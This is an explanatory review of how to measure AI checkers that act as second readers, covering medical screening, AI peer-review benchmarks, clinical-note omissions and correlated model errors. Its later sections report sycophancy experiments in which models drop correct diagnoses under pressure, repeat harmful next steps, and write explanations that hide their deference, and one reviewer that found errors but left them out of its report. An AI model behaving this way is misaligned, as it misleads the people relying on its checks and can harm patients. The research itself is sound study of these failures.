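Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain the correction with an invented scan of 500 patients. The scan is abnormal in 100 patients, and biopsies of 75 of them find disease in 50. It is normal in the other 400, and biopsies of 40 of them find disease in 5. Among patients with a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%. The correction applies the disease rate among biopsied patients in each group to the whole group. Two thirds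 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans is about 67 cases, and an eighth of the 400 with normal scans is 50. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 67 of 117, or 57%.

The method assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. Its estimate is also unstable when few cases are missed, as in any good screening programme. If two of the 40 had been ill instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in a published study of a self-administered test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. That study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case among its 435 participants would have lowered that to 70%.

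A subtler form of the bias arises when flagged and unflagged cases get different reference tests. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that using a better test on the flagged cases can make both sensitivity and specificity look too high. This is hard to avoid in mammography, because doctors can biopsy women they have recalled but can only follow up the others over time.

The direct remedy is to examine a random sample of the unflagged cases as carefully as the flagged ones. In the office, the checker with shared blind spots leaves 12 errors among some 9,400 unflagged files, and a random sample of 1,000 has about a one-in-four chance of containing none of them. The independent checker leaves four errors, which raises the chance of a clean sample to nearly two in three. A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that an office has the better checker.

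### How many errors a test needs

Suppose a checker catches all 300 errors in a test. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The test therefore cannot rule out a miss rate of 1% at 95% confidence. This is an example of the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Under this rule, if something never happens in n cases, the 95% interval for its rate runs from zero to 3/n.

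At an error rate of 1%, collecting those 300 errors takes 30,000 files, and someone has to establish the truth about every file. Measuring the checker's catch rate on errors the human missed takes even more files. A professional who catches 80% of errors misses 20 in every 10,000 files, so collecting 300 misses takes 150,000 files. In mammography, at the miss rate in the English CO-OPS records, it would take about 158,000 women and three years of follow-up.

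Few studies of AI checkers include enough cases to measure reliability precisely. Moshina and colleagues found that the AI system had marked five of the eight obvious misses among their interval cancers, but with so few cases the true rate could have been anywhere from about 25% to 91%. The problem is worse for subgroups. Warren and colleagues studied 45,602 women, yet 25 of their 29 subgroups contained fewer than 300 cancers. On images from Siemens machines, the pathway with AI was 5.7 percentage points less sensitive than two human readers, but this estimate was based on 35 cancers and the interval ran from 14.3 points worse to no difference. Accuracy on these images matters because Siemens makes 16% of the machines in the English programme but supplied only 0.9% of the images used to train the system.

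An enriched test set, which contains far more errors than ordinary work, can measure sensitivity with only a few hundred cases, but its precision figure doesn't carry over to ordinary work. A checker that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of error-free files has a precision of 94% if half the files contain an error. If 1% of files contain an error, the same checker's precision is 14%, and it is lower still once a professional has caught most of the errors. The sensitivity figure can also be unreliable. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching text, points out that researchers who collect sick and healthy cases separately tend to end up with clear-cut examples of both.

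Readers may also behave differently when errors are common. Nearly half of the 239 Norwegian examinations came from women who later had cancer, which may be one reason the experts marked so many examinations of healthy women. An expected error rate doesn't change how a mammography system with a fixed threshold marks examinations, but it can change how a language model checks work. The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment looked up more figures when its instructions gave a higher error rate.

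### Four figures for one checker

No single number describes a second reader's reliability. A report should give its sensitivity when working alone, the share of the human's misses that it catches, its precision at the error rate found in real work, and how much final decisions change after people act on its flags. The study by Warren and colleagues is unusual because it provides enough data for all four, though some must be calculated from the published percentages.

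| Quantity | Result in the London study |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity alone | The AI system flagged about 60% of the 723 cancers that appeared within 39 months |
| Catch rate on the human's misses | It flagged about 28% of the 371 cancers that the original screening had not found |
| Precision at the real error rate | About 12% of the women it flagged had one of these cancers |
| Change in the final decision | With AI as second reader, the pathway recalled 356 of the cancers, against 347 with two humans |

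The gain was nine extra cancers detected, which could be due to chance, although a reader who saw only the second row would expect about 100. Arbiters overruled the system on 93 women who had cancer, mostly ones whose cancers surfaced later. They also overruled it on 2,307 women who did not have cancer, so a rule that they should trust the system more would have produced more false positives.

Sensitivity also counts every miss alike, whether the checker overlooks a problem or praises it. In one case from *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, an instruction file mentioned a folder that did not exist. The human reviewer objected, while OpenCode listed the folder structure among the file's good points. Saying nothing would have left a colleague's doubts in place, but praise might have removed them, and that difference would show only in the final decision.

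### Accepted flags and correct flags

The share of a checker's comments that people accept is a weak measure of its reliability, though companies often report it because review software already records it. It covers only the comments the checker made, so a tool that corrected spelling and missed every serious bug could score 100%. *CR-Bench-v2* guards against this by giving one score for the share of known defects the checker found and another for the share of its comments a developer could act on.

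People can also be wrong when they accept or reject a checker's findings. In London, arbiters overruled the AI system on 93 cancers, which a measure based on acceptance would count as failures of the system. The arbiters were dissatisfied with its assessment in 87% of those cases, compared with 48% of all the cases they arbitrated with AI. They also let 817 of its 3,124 false alarms stand, which the same measure would count as successes.

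Some of the 93 rejections had a good reason. The system draws a box around each suspicious area. Researchers knew the true position of the cancer in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those 84, every box was in the wrong place. Across the whole study, the system flagged 27% of interval cancers if any flag on the right woman counts, but only 16% if the box has to contain the tumour. A flag in the wrong place might still lead to a scan that finds the cancer, or the arbiters might see healthy tissue in the box and send the woman home.

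A checker may mark the right place without persuading anyone. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* covers 120 Norwegian interval cancers to which an AI system had given its highest score. The system had marked the right place in 93 of them, but in 37 of those 93, radiologists who knew where the tumour was still classified the original mammogram as negative.

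Code allows a stricter test of whether a checker has correctly diagnosed the fault it flags. In the *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, a second AI system revises the program using only the checker's comments, and the benchmark then runs tests on the revised program. A comment that points to the faulty line but misdiagnoses the fault will rarely lead to a repair that passes.

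## Tests on documents with planted or known errors

In December 2025, Bianchi and colleagues tested a checker that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, using AI papers in which they had planted 90 errors. It caught 60% of the errors overall, with rates of 66.7% in mathematics, 61.9% in tables and figures, 55.9% in running text and 53.8% in cross-references. With so few errors of each type, these differences could be due to chance.

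The study's authors checked the AI checker's flags on published papers. These papers had all passed peer review, so each confirmed flag is a natural mistake that human readers had missed or let stand. The authors rated most of the 263 confirmed mistakes as minor and 86 as substantive, meaning that they could change a result or mislead a reader. The checker also rated 62 of those 86 as substantive. The precision figure needs some caution because the authors judged the flags themselves and sampled only papers in which the checker had already flagged something it rated as substantive.

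### Newer models on scientific papers

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. Nearly every altered copy had one wrong citation, one wrong number, one mathematical error and one broader fault, such as an abstract that contradicts the body. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. They also used unaltered copies to measure how often each system raised a false alarm.

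The choice of model and the wording of the request both made a large difference. When asked for a referee's report in a single sentence, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Detailed instructions for each kind of check raised Claude to 53.3% and Gemini to 37.3% but left GPT-5.5 almost unchanged. On the machine-learning papers, the same instructions helped all three models. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found a similar effect when it tested two weaker models on 145 errors. Asking them to verify the manuscript raised the share they caught from 12.1% to 22.2%. With the ordinary request, neither model noticed any of the reversed trends.

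Tools helped with errors that a calculation can expose. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run programs and download papers. It wrote Python scripts and caught 91.1% of the numerical errors in astrophysics, while the same Claude model with the same detailed instructions but no tools caught 79.1%. Claude Code never downloaded a cited paper, though, and caught only 26.7% of the citation errors. Skepthical, a reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built, has to read the cited papers, and it caught 46.7%. In machine learning, requiring this reading gave no clear advantage, apparently because the models already knew much of the literature.

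Fewer than 10% of most systems' flags on the unaltered copies were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the stronger systems. Nearly all of these judgements came from AI models and automatic calculations, and a person checked the verdicts on detected errors for only one paper.

Two other tests from 2026 had similar overall results. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields. The best system in their test, OpenAIReview, reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. This raised the share of planted errors that GPT-5.5 caught from 59.8% to 71.6%. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The table gives the best system in each test.

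| Test | Material | Best system | Errors caught | Flags judged wrong | Hardest kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 errors in AI papers | Checker built on GPT-5 | 60.0% | 16.8% | Cross-references (53.8% caught) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 papers in eight fields | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | Not measured | Small changes to formulas (47.3%) |
| Litvak | 100 errors in psychology papers | GPT-5.5 | 71% | Not measured | Deleted information |
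| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 errors in astrophysics | Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% | Citations (46.7%) |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 errors in machine learning | GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 81.1% | 13.0% | Citations (57.8%) |

These percentages depend partly on how hard each tester made the errors to find. The models caught almost every error in Litvak's first set, so he replaced it with subtler ones. The hardest kinds of error also varied. Mathematics was the easiest category for Bianchi and colleagues' checker, while changed formulas were the hardest for OpenAIReview. All of these systems ran on models available by mid-2026, and current models probably catch more.

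A checker can also find an error and fail to report it. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best reviewer, built on a small model, reported 27% of the errors. It had identified some of the others in its working log but left them out of the final review.

### When scientists judge the criticisms

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (May 2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' original human reviewers and others from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had read the same manuscripts. The scientists, working in their own fields, judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether it was well enough supported.

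| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Weakest human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but a larger share of their correct points mattered. One reason may be that the researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged 8.8 and had room for small points. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human in the last column is larger than chance would explain.

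The scientists' written comments help to explain the false alarms. They complained most often that the AI reviewer did not know what a field accepts as normal. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its analysis, but a specialist pointed out that such material stays inside CERN, the European physics laboratory, and that nobody expects authors to release it. The scientists also often complained that the AI reviewer said something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude objected that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias in its climate models, although the paper devoted an equation and several lines to that correction. But the scientists praised the AI reviewers for reading the submitted code, a task that one scientist said takes too long to do regularly.

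Kim, Yoon and colleagues then tested newer models, using the human criticisms that experts had confirmed as an answer key and an AI judge to do the marking. With at most five criticisms per paper, GPT-5.4 matched 26.6% of the key, and 93.8% of its own criticisms met all three standards. Claude Opus 4.7 matched 39.0%, but only 71.5% of its criticisms met the standards. When GPT-5.4 could make up to fifteen criticisms, it matched 42.3% with no loss of precision, so the lower limit had kept it from including good criticisms.

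### Missing information

Seven errors went undetected by every system in Litvak's test, and all were deletions. From one paper he had removed the preregistration details and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask whether some results had gone unreported, but no system flagged this possibility.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined this weakness in clinical notes. The checkers, called judges in the paper, read the transcript of a consultation and the note that should record it. The researchers built pairs of notes that differed in one fact. In 293 pairs the flawed note lacked a fact from the transcript, and in another 202 it contained an added or altered one. They tested eight versions of a checker, all running on the same GPT-family model. The versions differed in whether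 they looked only for unsupported statements or also for missing ones, whether they gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether they answered once or eight times.

The first measure was how often a checker rated the flawed note below the same note without the flaw, with ties counting as half. The eight versions scored 79 to 94% when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 50 to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would score 50%.

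In real use, a checker has no error-free copy of the same note to compare with. When given one note at a time, the best of the scoring versions flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, which is no better than chance. The yes-or-no versions that looked for missing facts flagged 40 to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones.

Fox and colleagues tried five remedies. The first three were the choices that distinguish the eight versions: asking about completeness, using a score, and asking eight times. Together they raised the paired result from 50% to 63%. The fourth was an explicit instruction to report omissions, which raised one checker's detection rate from 13.1% to 25.6%, but the checker still flagged 12.1% of complete notes. The fifth was an automatic optimiser that rewrote the instructions, but its apparent gains disappeared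 on new notes.

Their explanation is that an added statement gives the checker something to compare with the transcript, whereas an omission leaves nothing in the note to check. Turning the search for omissions into a series of lookups helped. One step lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another checks whether each fact is in the note. Flagging a note whenever a critical fact was absent caught 24.6% of the omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure, with more room to reason, caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes. When the note still mentioned the omitted fact elsewhere, the single prompt caught 4 of 57 omissions and the series of lookups caught none.

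How often a checker misses omissions depends on the model. With one of the original scoring prompts, a Gemini-family checker caught about 20% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate below 4%, though it was also allowed to reason at greater length. It was still much better at spotting added or altered facts than omitted ones.

Physicians may not have this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the planted errors and did about equally well on omissions and wrong statements, so they too missed most omissions. The comparison is only suggestive, because the task was different and Fox and colleagues did not test physicians on their own notes.

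People often leave facts out of the notes they write. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In one collection of 53 notes, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies. A concise note can legitimately omit some facts, but a checker that mainly recognises wrong statements would miss many of the omissions that matter.

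Fox and colleagues also tested the best of their eight versions on MEDEC, a set of clinical texts in which physicians have labelled the errors, all of which are wrong statements. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the checker caught 51.3% of the errors in a sample of 300 texts, even though it had no transcript to consult. When a checker was also asked to check completeness, it flagged more of the faulty texts (96.8% instead of 87.8%) but also more of the correct ones (72.9% instead of 52.8%), and it was no better at telling the two apart.

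### Whether different models miss different errors

Several models together catch more errors than the best one alone. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, six models together caught 83.3% of the errors, compared with 71.6% for the best single model. In Litvak's test, all the systems together caught 93 of 100 errors, compared with 71 for the best single system. Pooling also collects every system's false alarms, which neither study measured.

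Research on questions with fixed answers suggests that models are less varied than this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) as finding the same trend. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for people's.

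Errors that models share do more harm when the models vote on an answer than when they search a document for errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote fails because nobody knows which model to believe. When models check a document, one model's flag can be enough, because a person can look at the passage and decide, though that person also spends time on false flags.

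The overlap between checkers also depends on how they work. In astrophysics, Zubeldia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between the errors that Skepthical and Claude Code caught, but only about 0.04 for citation errors and for numerical errors, so their misses in those two categories are almost independent. Skepthical missed 20% of the numerical errors and Claude Code missed 8.9%, so about 2% would get past both.

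*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) tested whether a second model finds errors that the first misses. It used 150 errors planted in 30 Korean-language programs, tutorials and talk scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had written them, so the test concerns AI checking AI. In a fresh session, Claude found 56 of the errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude had also found, so together they found 85 (56.7%). A second review by Claude would have raised Claude's total to only 64 (42.7%).

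With Claude as the first reader, GPT-5.4's catch rate on the first reader's misses was 31% (29 of 94 errors), compared with 63% (35 of 56) on the errors Claude had caught. If the two models' misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 errors, but they both missed 65. Although the models missed some different errors, they tended to miss the same hard ones.

The benefit of combining different models is less certain than the 56.7% suggests. Of the 145 errors for which Song could compare the two approaches, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 and one review by each model found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the gain may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The 56.7% was also the highest result from several combinations of runs, the lowest of which was 44.7%, and nobody checked by hand whether the scoring program had matched comments to errors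 correctly.

When an AI checks people's work, its overlap with a human reader matters more than its overlap with other models. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that one AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same as a second human did (25.8%). No human reviewer had raised 26% of the AI criticisms, and 81.8% of those were correct. But when they paired individual criticisms of the same paper, 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% from two humans. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found the same pattern in cancer research, where models named similar limitations in a paper while experts named different ones. The first AI reviewer therefore seems to add about as much variety as another person, and a second AI reviewer less.

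Humans and AI systems also comment on different things. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the comments on 70 machine-learning papers by subject. Human reviewers wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about novelty and other questions about the whole paper. The AI systems concentrated on claims, experiments and mathematics.

### Natural errors, limited time and the author's response

In several of these tests, AI models wrote the planted errors. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, one model proposed the errors and another screened them, so models may notice them easily. The researchers checked 40 by hand and judged 33 to be genuine errors, but that does not show whether people make errors like these. It is also not known how often each kind of error occurs in real papers. Litvak spread his errors evenly across categories, so 71% overstates what GPT-5.5 would catch in practice if authors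 leave out important information more often than they make statistical mistakes.

The tests also don't account for time pressure on the person reading the flags. GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning caught 66 of the errors in Litvak's test, but it made 704 comments on ten papers. An author would have about 70 comments to read per paper, and nobody knows how many of the comments that didn't match those errors were right.

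These tests also mostly don't measure what authors do with a flag, but Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview on a public website and recorded how people responded. Users saw 27,587 comments and voted on 690 of them, liking 407 and disliking 283. An AI model sorted the dislikes by probable reason and attributed 109 to false alarms and 63 to correct points that the author had dismissed. Users could also mark a comment as resolved, and did so for 41% of the comments they disliked and 24% of those they liked. Some people probably used the button to dismiss comments, so marking a comment as resolved does not show that anyone corrected the paper.

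## Experiments on whether the AI defers to the person it checks

Tests with planted errors measure how many errors a checker catches, but not whether it would have caught more without seeing the author's conclusions. That requires an experiment in which the same system judges the same case with and without those conclusions. Most of these experiments come from medicine, where language models now comment on doctors' diagnoses. The experiments test for sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user whether or not the user is right.

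### A trial with the AI's opinion before or after the doctor's

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Two physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

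All the doctors used a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. In one group, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group used the AI as a second reader. Its 43 doctors answered first, pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and then kept or revised them.

Doctors averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% without AI. The 75% is from answers the 43 doctors gave before consulting the AI, so some of their gain may come from looking at the case twice. The gap between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. The AI's own answers averaged 87%, not clearly different from the doctors' scores with its help. When the AI went second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

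The system's instructions told it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. The transcripts suggested that it often did not, so Everett and colleagues compared its supposedly independent lists with doctors' lists in 58 cases, 29 from each group. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the AI went second, but in only 3% of those where it went first. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. For the AI-first cases, they used the answers of a doctor in the other group, which the AI had never seen, so the 3% is the rate at which the lists matched by coincidence.

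A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but copying may not explain all of it. The system may have included some of the doctor's diagnoses among its five in order to discuss them. It may also have used the doctor's wording for diagnoses it would have listed anyway, which would have made it easier for GPT-4o, the model that compared the lists, to find matches. The analysis was also post hoc and covered only two of the six cases. A large overlap is not necessarily harmful, because some of the doctors' suggestions were good.

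### The same cases with and without the doctor's notes

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) then ran a controlled version, reported in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They gave GPT-4o the trial's cases 20 times with the doctor's notes and 20 times without. At least three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in 79.4% of its lists when it had the notes and in 8.3% when it did not. The model, instructions and cases were the same, so the notes must have caused the difference, though shared wording could still account for some of it.

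The main experiment tested eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some models ran with different amounts of reasoning, which made 21 settings in all. In each setting, the model diagnosed every case from the description alone, then with an expert's notes, and then with misleading ones. The expert's notes listed the diagnoses discussed in the journal, including the right one. For the misleading notes, the researchers deleted the right diagnosis and replaced the next steps with poor ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

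The expert's notes raised the share of lists that included the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average. This gain is weak evidence of the models' reasoning, because a model that copied the expert's whole list would always include the right answer. The misleading notes lowered the share by 5.4 points on average. This result is more useful for judging a second reader, because it concerns cases in which the doctor has missed the diagnosis. For example, GPT-5 without reasoning included the right diagnosis 75.5% of the time when it read the case alone, but deference reduced that by about a seventh, to 65.1%, when it read notes that omitted the diagnosis.

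The loss varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro showed no measurable loss. Lopez and colleagues also had a scripted doctor dispute each model's final diagnosis. The doctor argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis if the model had chosen the right one, and for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen a wrong one.

| Model | Change in right diagnoses listed, after misleading notes | Gave up a right diagnosis | Accepted a correction when wrong |
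|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 points | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | −17.2 points | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | −11.7 points | 74.6% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | −10.4 points | 45.7% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | −3.9 points | 6.6% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 points | 5.6 to 7.3% | 26.3 to 27.5% |

The models that kept their correct answers when challenged also kept their incorrect ones. In a second reader, keeping a wrong answer is probably a lesser fault than giving up a right one, because a person can overrule a mistaken flag but cannot act on one that the checker has withdrawn. But arguing with such a checker is a poor way to find out whether its flag is right.

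The misleading notes also contained 246 next steps that clinicians had rated as harmful. A step counted as repeated if the model included it in any of 20 runs. GPT-4o repeated 90.2% of the steps that could cause severe harm and 77.8% of those that could cause death. Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 31.1% and 11.1% of the same two groups. The notes probably explain little of Gemini's figures, since its overlap with the harmful steps was at most about half a point higher with the notes than without them. When a model copies a harmful step into its plan, the doctor who suggested the step may take that as independent confirmation.

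### Whose opinion changes the answer

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, August 2026) is a pilot that included newer ones. Four of Anthropic's Claude models answered 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. After answering, each model received a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. Claude Opus 5 had answered 13 of the questions correctly. It gave up 10 of those answers when the false finding was attributed to a radiologist, but only one when it came from the tool. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, gave up most of its correct answers in both cases.

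The false finding may have been adopted more often from the radiologist than from the tool because of how it was delivered, not because of the radiologist's name. The radiologist's claim appeared as ordinary text in the conversation, whereas the tool's finding appeared as structured data, and only if the model chose to use the tool. Claude Sonnet 5 did not call the tool in 7 of its 15 cases, and the main analysis counted these as resisting the false finding. With so few cases, the percentages are also very uncertain. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in arithmetic, where all nine models tested adopted wrong answers more often when they came from a tool than from a user.

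Larger experiments support the view that a doctor's standing matters. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions, so that every claim reached the model in the same way. When the sentence attributed a wrong answer to an authority, GPT-5.4 chose that answer 71 percentage points more often than without the sentence. The increase was 53 points with a neutral source and 4 points with a patient. In *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), users challenged correct answers from five open models. The odds that a model gave in were 2.62 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson.

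Even a patient can change a current model's diagnosis by persisting. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), simulated patients repeated a mistaken belief about their condition three times without adding new symptoms. When the belief was close to the right diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of these conversations, often to something the patient had not suggested. Across the models, patients who only voiced mild doubt changed the diagnosis more often than most patients who proposed one. A checker may therefore drop a correct flag just because someone objects to it.

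The effect of giving reasons is less consistent. GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong answer in 49% of Linzmayer and Elhadad's questions when the added sentence only stated it, but in 21% when the sentence gave made-up evidence for it. But *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that suggesting a wrong answer to a probability problem reduced performance by 34% when the answer came with a full worked solution, compared with 11% and 7% for simpler suggestions. An isolated false claim may be easier to refute than a chain of mostly sound steps, and finished professional work usually looks more like the worked solution.

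Readers can't easily tell from a checker's report whether it has deferred. GPT-5.4's visible response did not mention the asserted answer 87% of the time. Another AI model, which searched the visible responses for signs that the asserted answer had influenced the decision, caught at most 32% of the affected decisions for any model. The explanations in the imaging pilot were actively misleading. In one case, Opus 5 had described the patient's diaphragm as normally curved. After the radiologist's false claim, it wrote that the curve was missing and cited the image as evidence.

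### Why a checker cannot simply ignore the first reader

A doctor's opinion is evidence, so a model may be right to change its answer after reading it. *BASIL* (2025) therefore measures sycophancy against Bayes' rule, which gives how far a belief should shift in response to new evidence.

Suppose a checker, reading a case alone, puts the probability of a disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The doctor, judging separately, names that disease. If doctors name it in 80% of similar patients who have it and in 5% of those who do not, the doctor's opinion multiplies the odds by 16, to 4 to 1. The probability is now 80%, so a rational checker should agree with the doctor.

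Counting that agreement as a second opinion leads to overconfidence. An arbiter who combines the checker's 80% with the doctor's opinion multiplies the odds by 16 a second time and arrives at 98%, although the evidence supports only 80%. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that even a perfectly rational person who treats answers shaped by their own belief as independent evidence becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth.

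How far a model should move toward the doctor's opinion therefore depends on its job, as *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also argues. An adviser who must give one final answer should use that opinion. A second reader should report the 20% and leave the arbiter to weigh it against the doctor's view.

In practice, the opinion can be hard to leave out because a clinical note mixes the doctor's conclusions with facts the checker needs, such as what the doctor felt by hand when examining the patient. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that a wrong diagnosis can also pass from one note to the next until it looks like established history. Removing the conclusion from the current note would not remove that error.

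### Reading the case before the notes

The most direct remedy is a blind read, in which the checker judges the case before it receives the first reader's conclusions. Lopez and colleagues recommend this for models that defer easily. In their experiment, a blind read would have prevented the 29.8-point loss that misleading notes caused for GPT-4o. Telling a model to think independently is not enough, because the models in both this experiment and the Everett trial were told to and still deferred.

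*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports a similar effect outside medicine. In its experiments, seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged people's conduct and opinions differently when replying to those people than when assessing the same material independently.

Answering first does not stop a model from giving in later in the conversation. In the test by Ping and colleagues, models gave in to a false claim in 6.99% of cases when the claim came after their answer and in 2.53% when it came with the question. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since the first covers only answers that had been right. Ping and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found the opposite pattern. But the Claude models in the imaging pilot also abandoned answers they had already given. The checker's blind answer therefore needs to be recorded where the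 arbiter can see it, whatever the checker says later.

A stricter design uses separate systems. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) describes a checker in which an image classifier scores an X-ray for nine conditions without access to the radiologist's report. A small language model then compares the scores with the report and flags disagreements. The language model could still defer to the report, so the test paired every report once with scores that agreed with it and once with scores that did not. A checker that always accepted the report would have been right half the time. The trained model was right on 98.5% of the pairs, a set of keyword rules on 80.5%, and the same model without the special training on about 50%. The answer key came from automatic labels and the classifier's own scores, so these figures do not show how many real reporting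 errors the system would find.

A system that checks finished work can still start with the source material. Fox and colleagues' checker, for example, lists the facts in a consultation before it receives the note.

A blind read leaves out whatever the first reader knows that is not in the file, and it probably produces more disagreements for someone to settle. Neither Everett nor Lopez tested two blind reads followed by arbitration, as in breast screening. Showing the doctor the AI's answer first keeps the AI independent, but the doctor may then anchor on it.

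### More reasoning, stated doubt and repeated runs

Extra reasoning helped some models. It reduced the points GPT-5 lost to misleading notes from 10.4 to between 1.7 and 4.4, but made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. In two open models examined by Ping and colleagues, the model gave in to less than 2% of challenges when it spent little of its reasoning reconsidering its own answer, and to about 77% when it spent more than 40% of its reasoning doing so. This is only a correlation, since a model that is about to give in may reconsider more.

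A model can change its answers less often and still be as deferential as before. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) explains that an answer changes only if the user's influence outweighs the model's confidence in it. Training or reasoning may raise that confidence without reducing the user's influence. The model would then still defer on the cases it finds hard, which may well be the ones the first reader missed.

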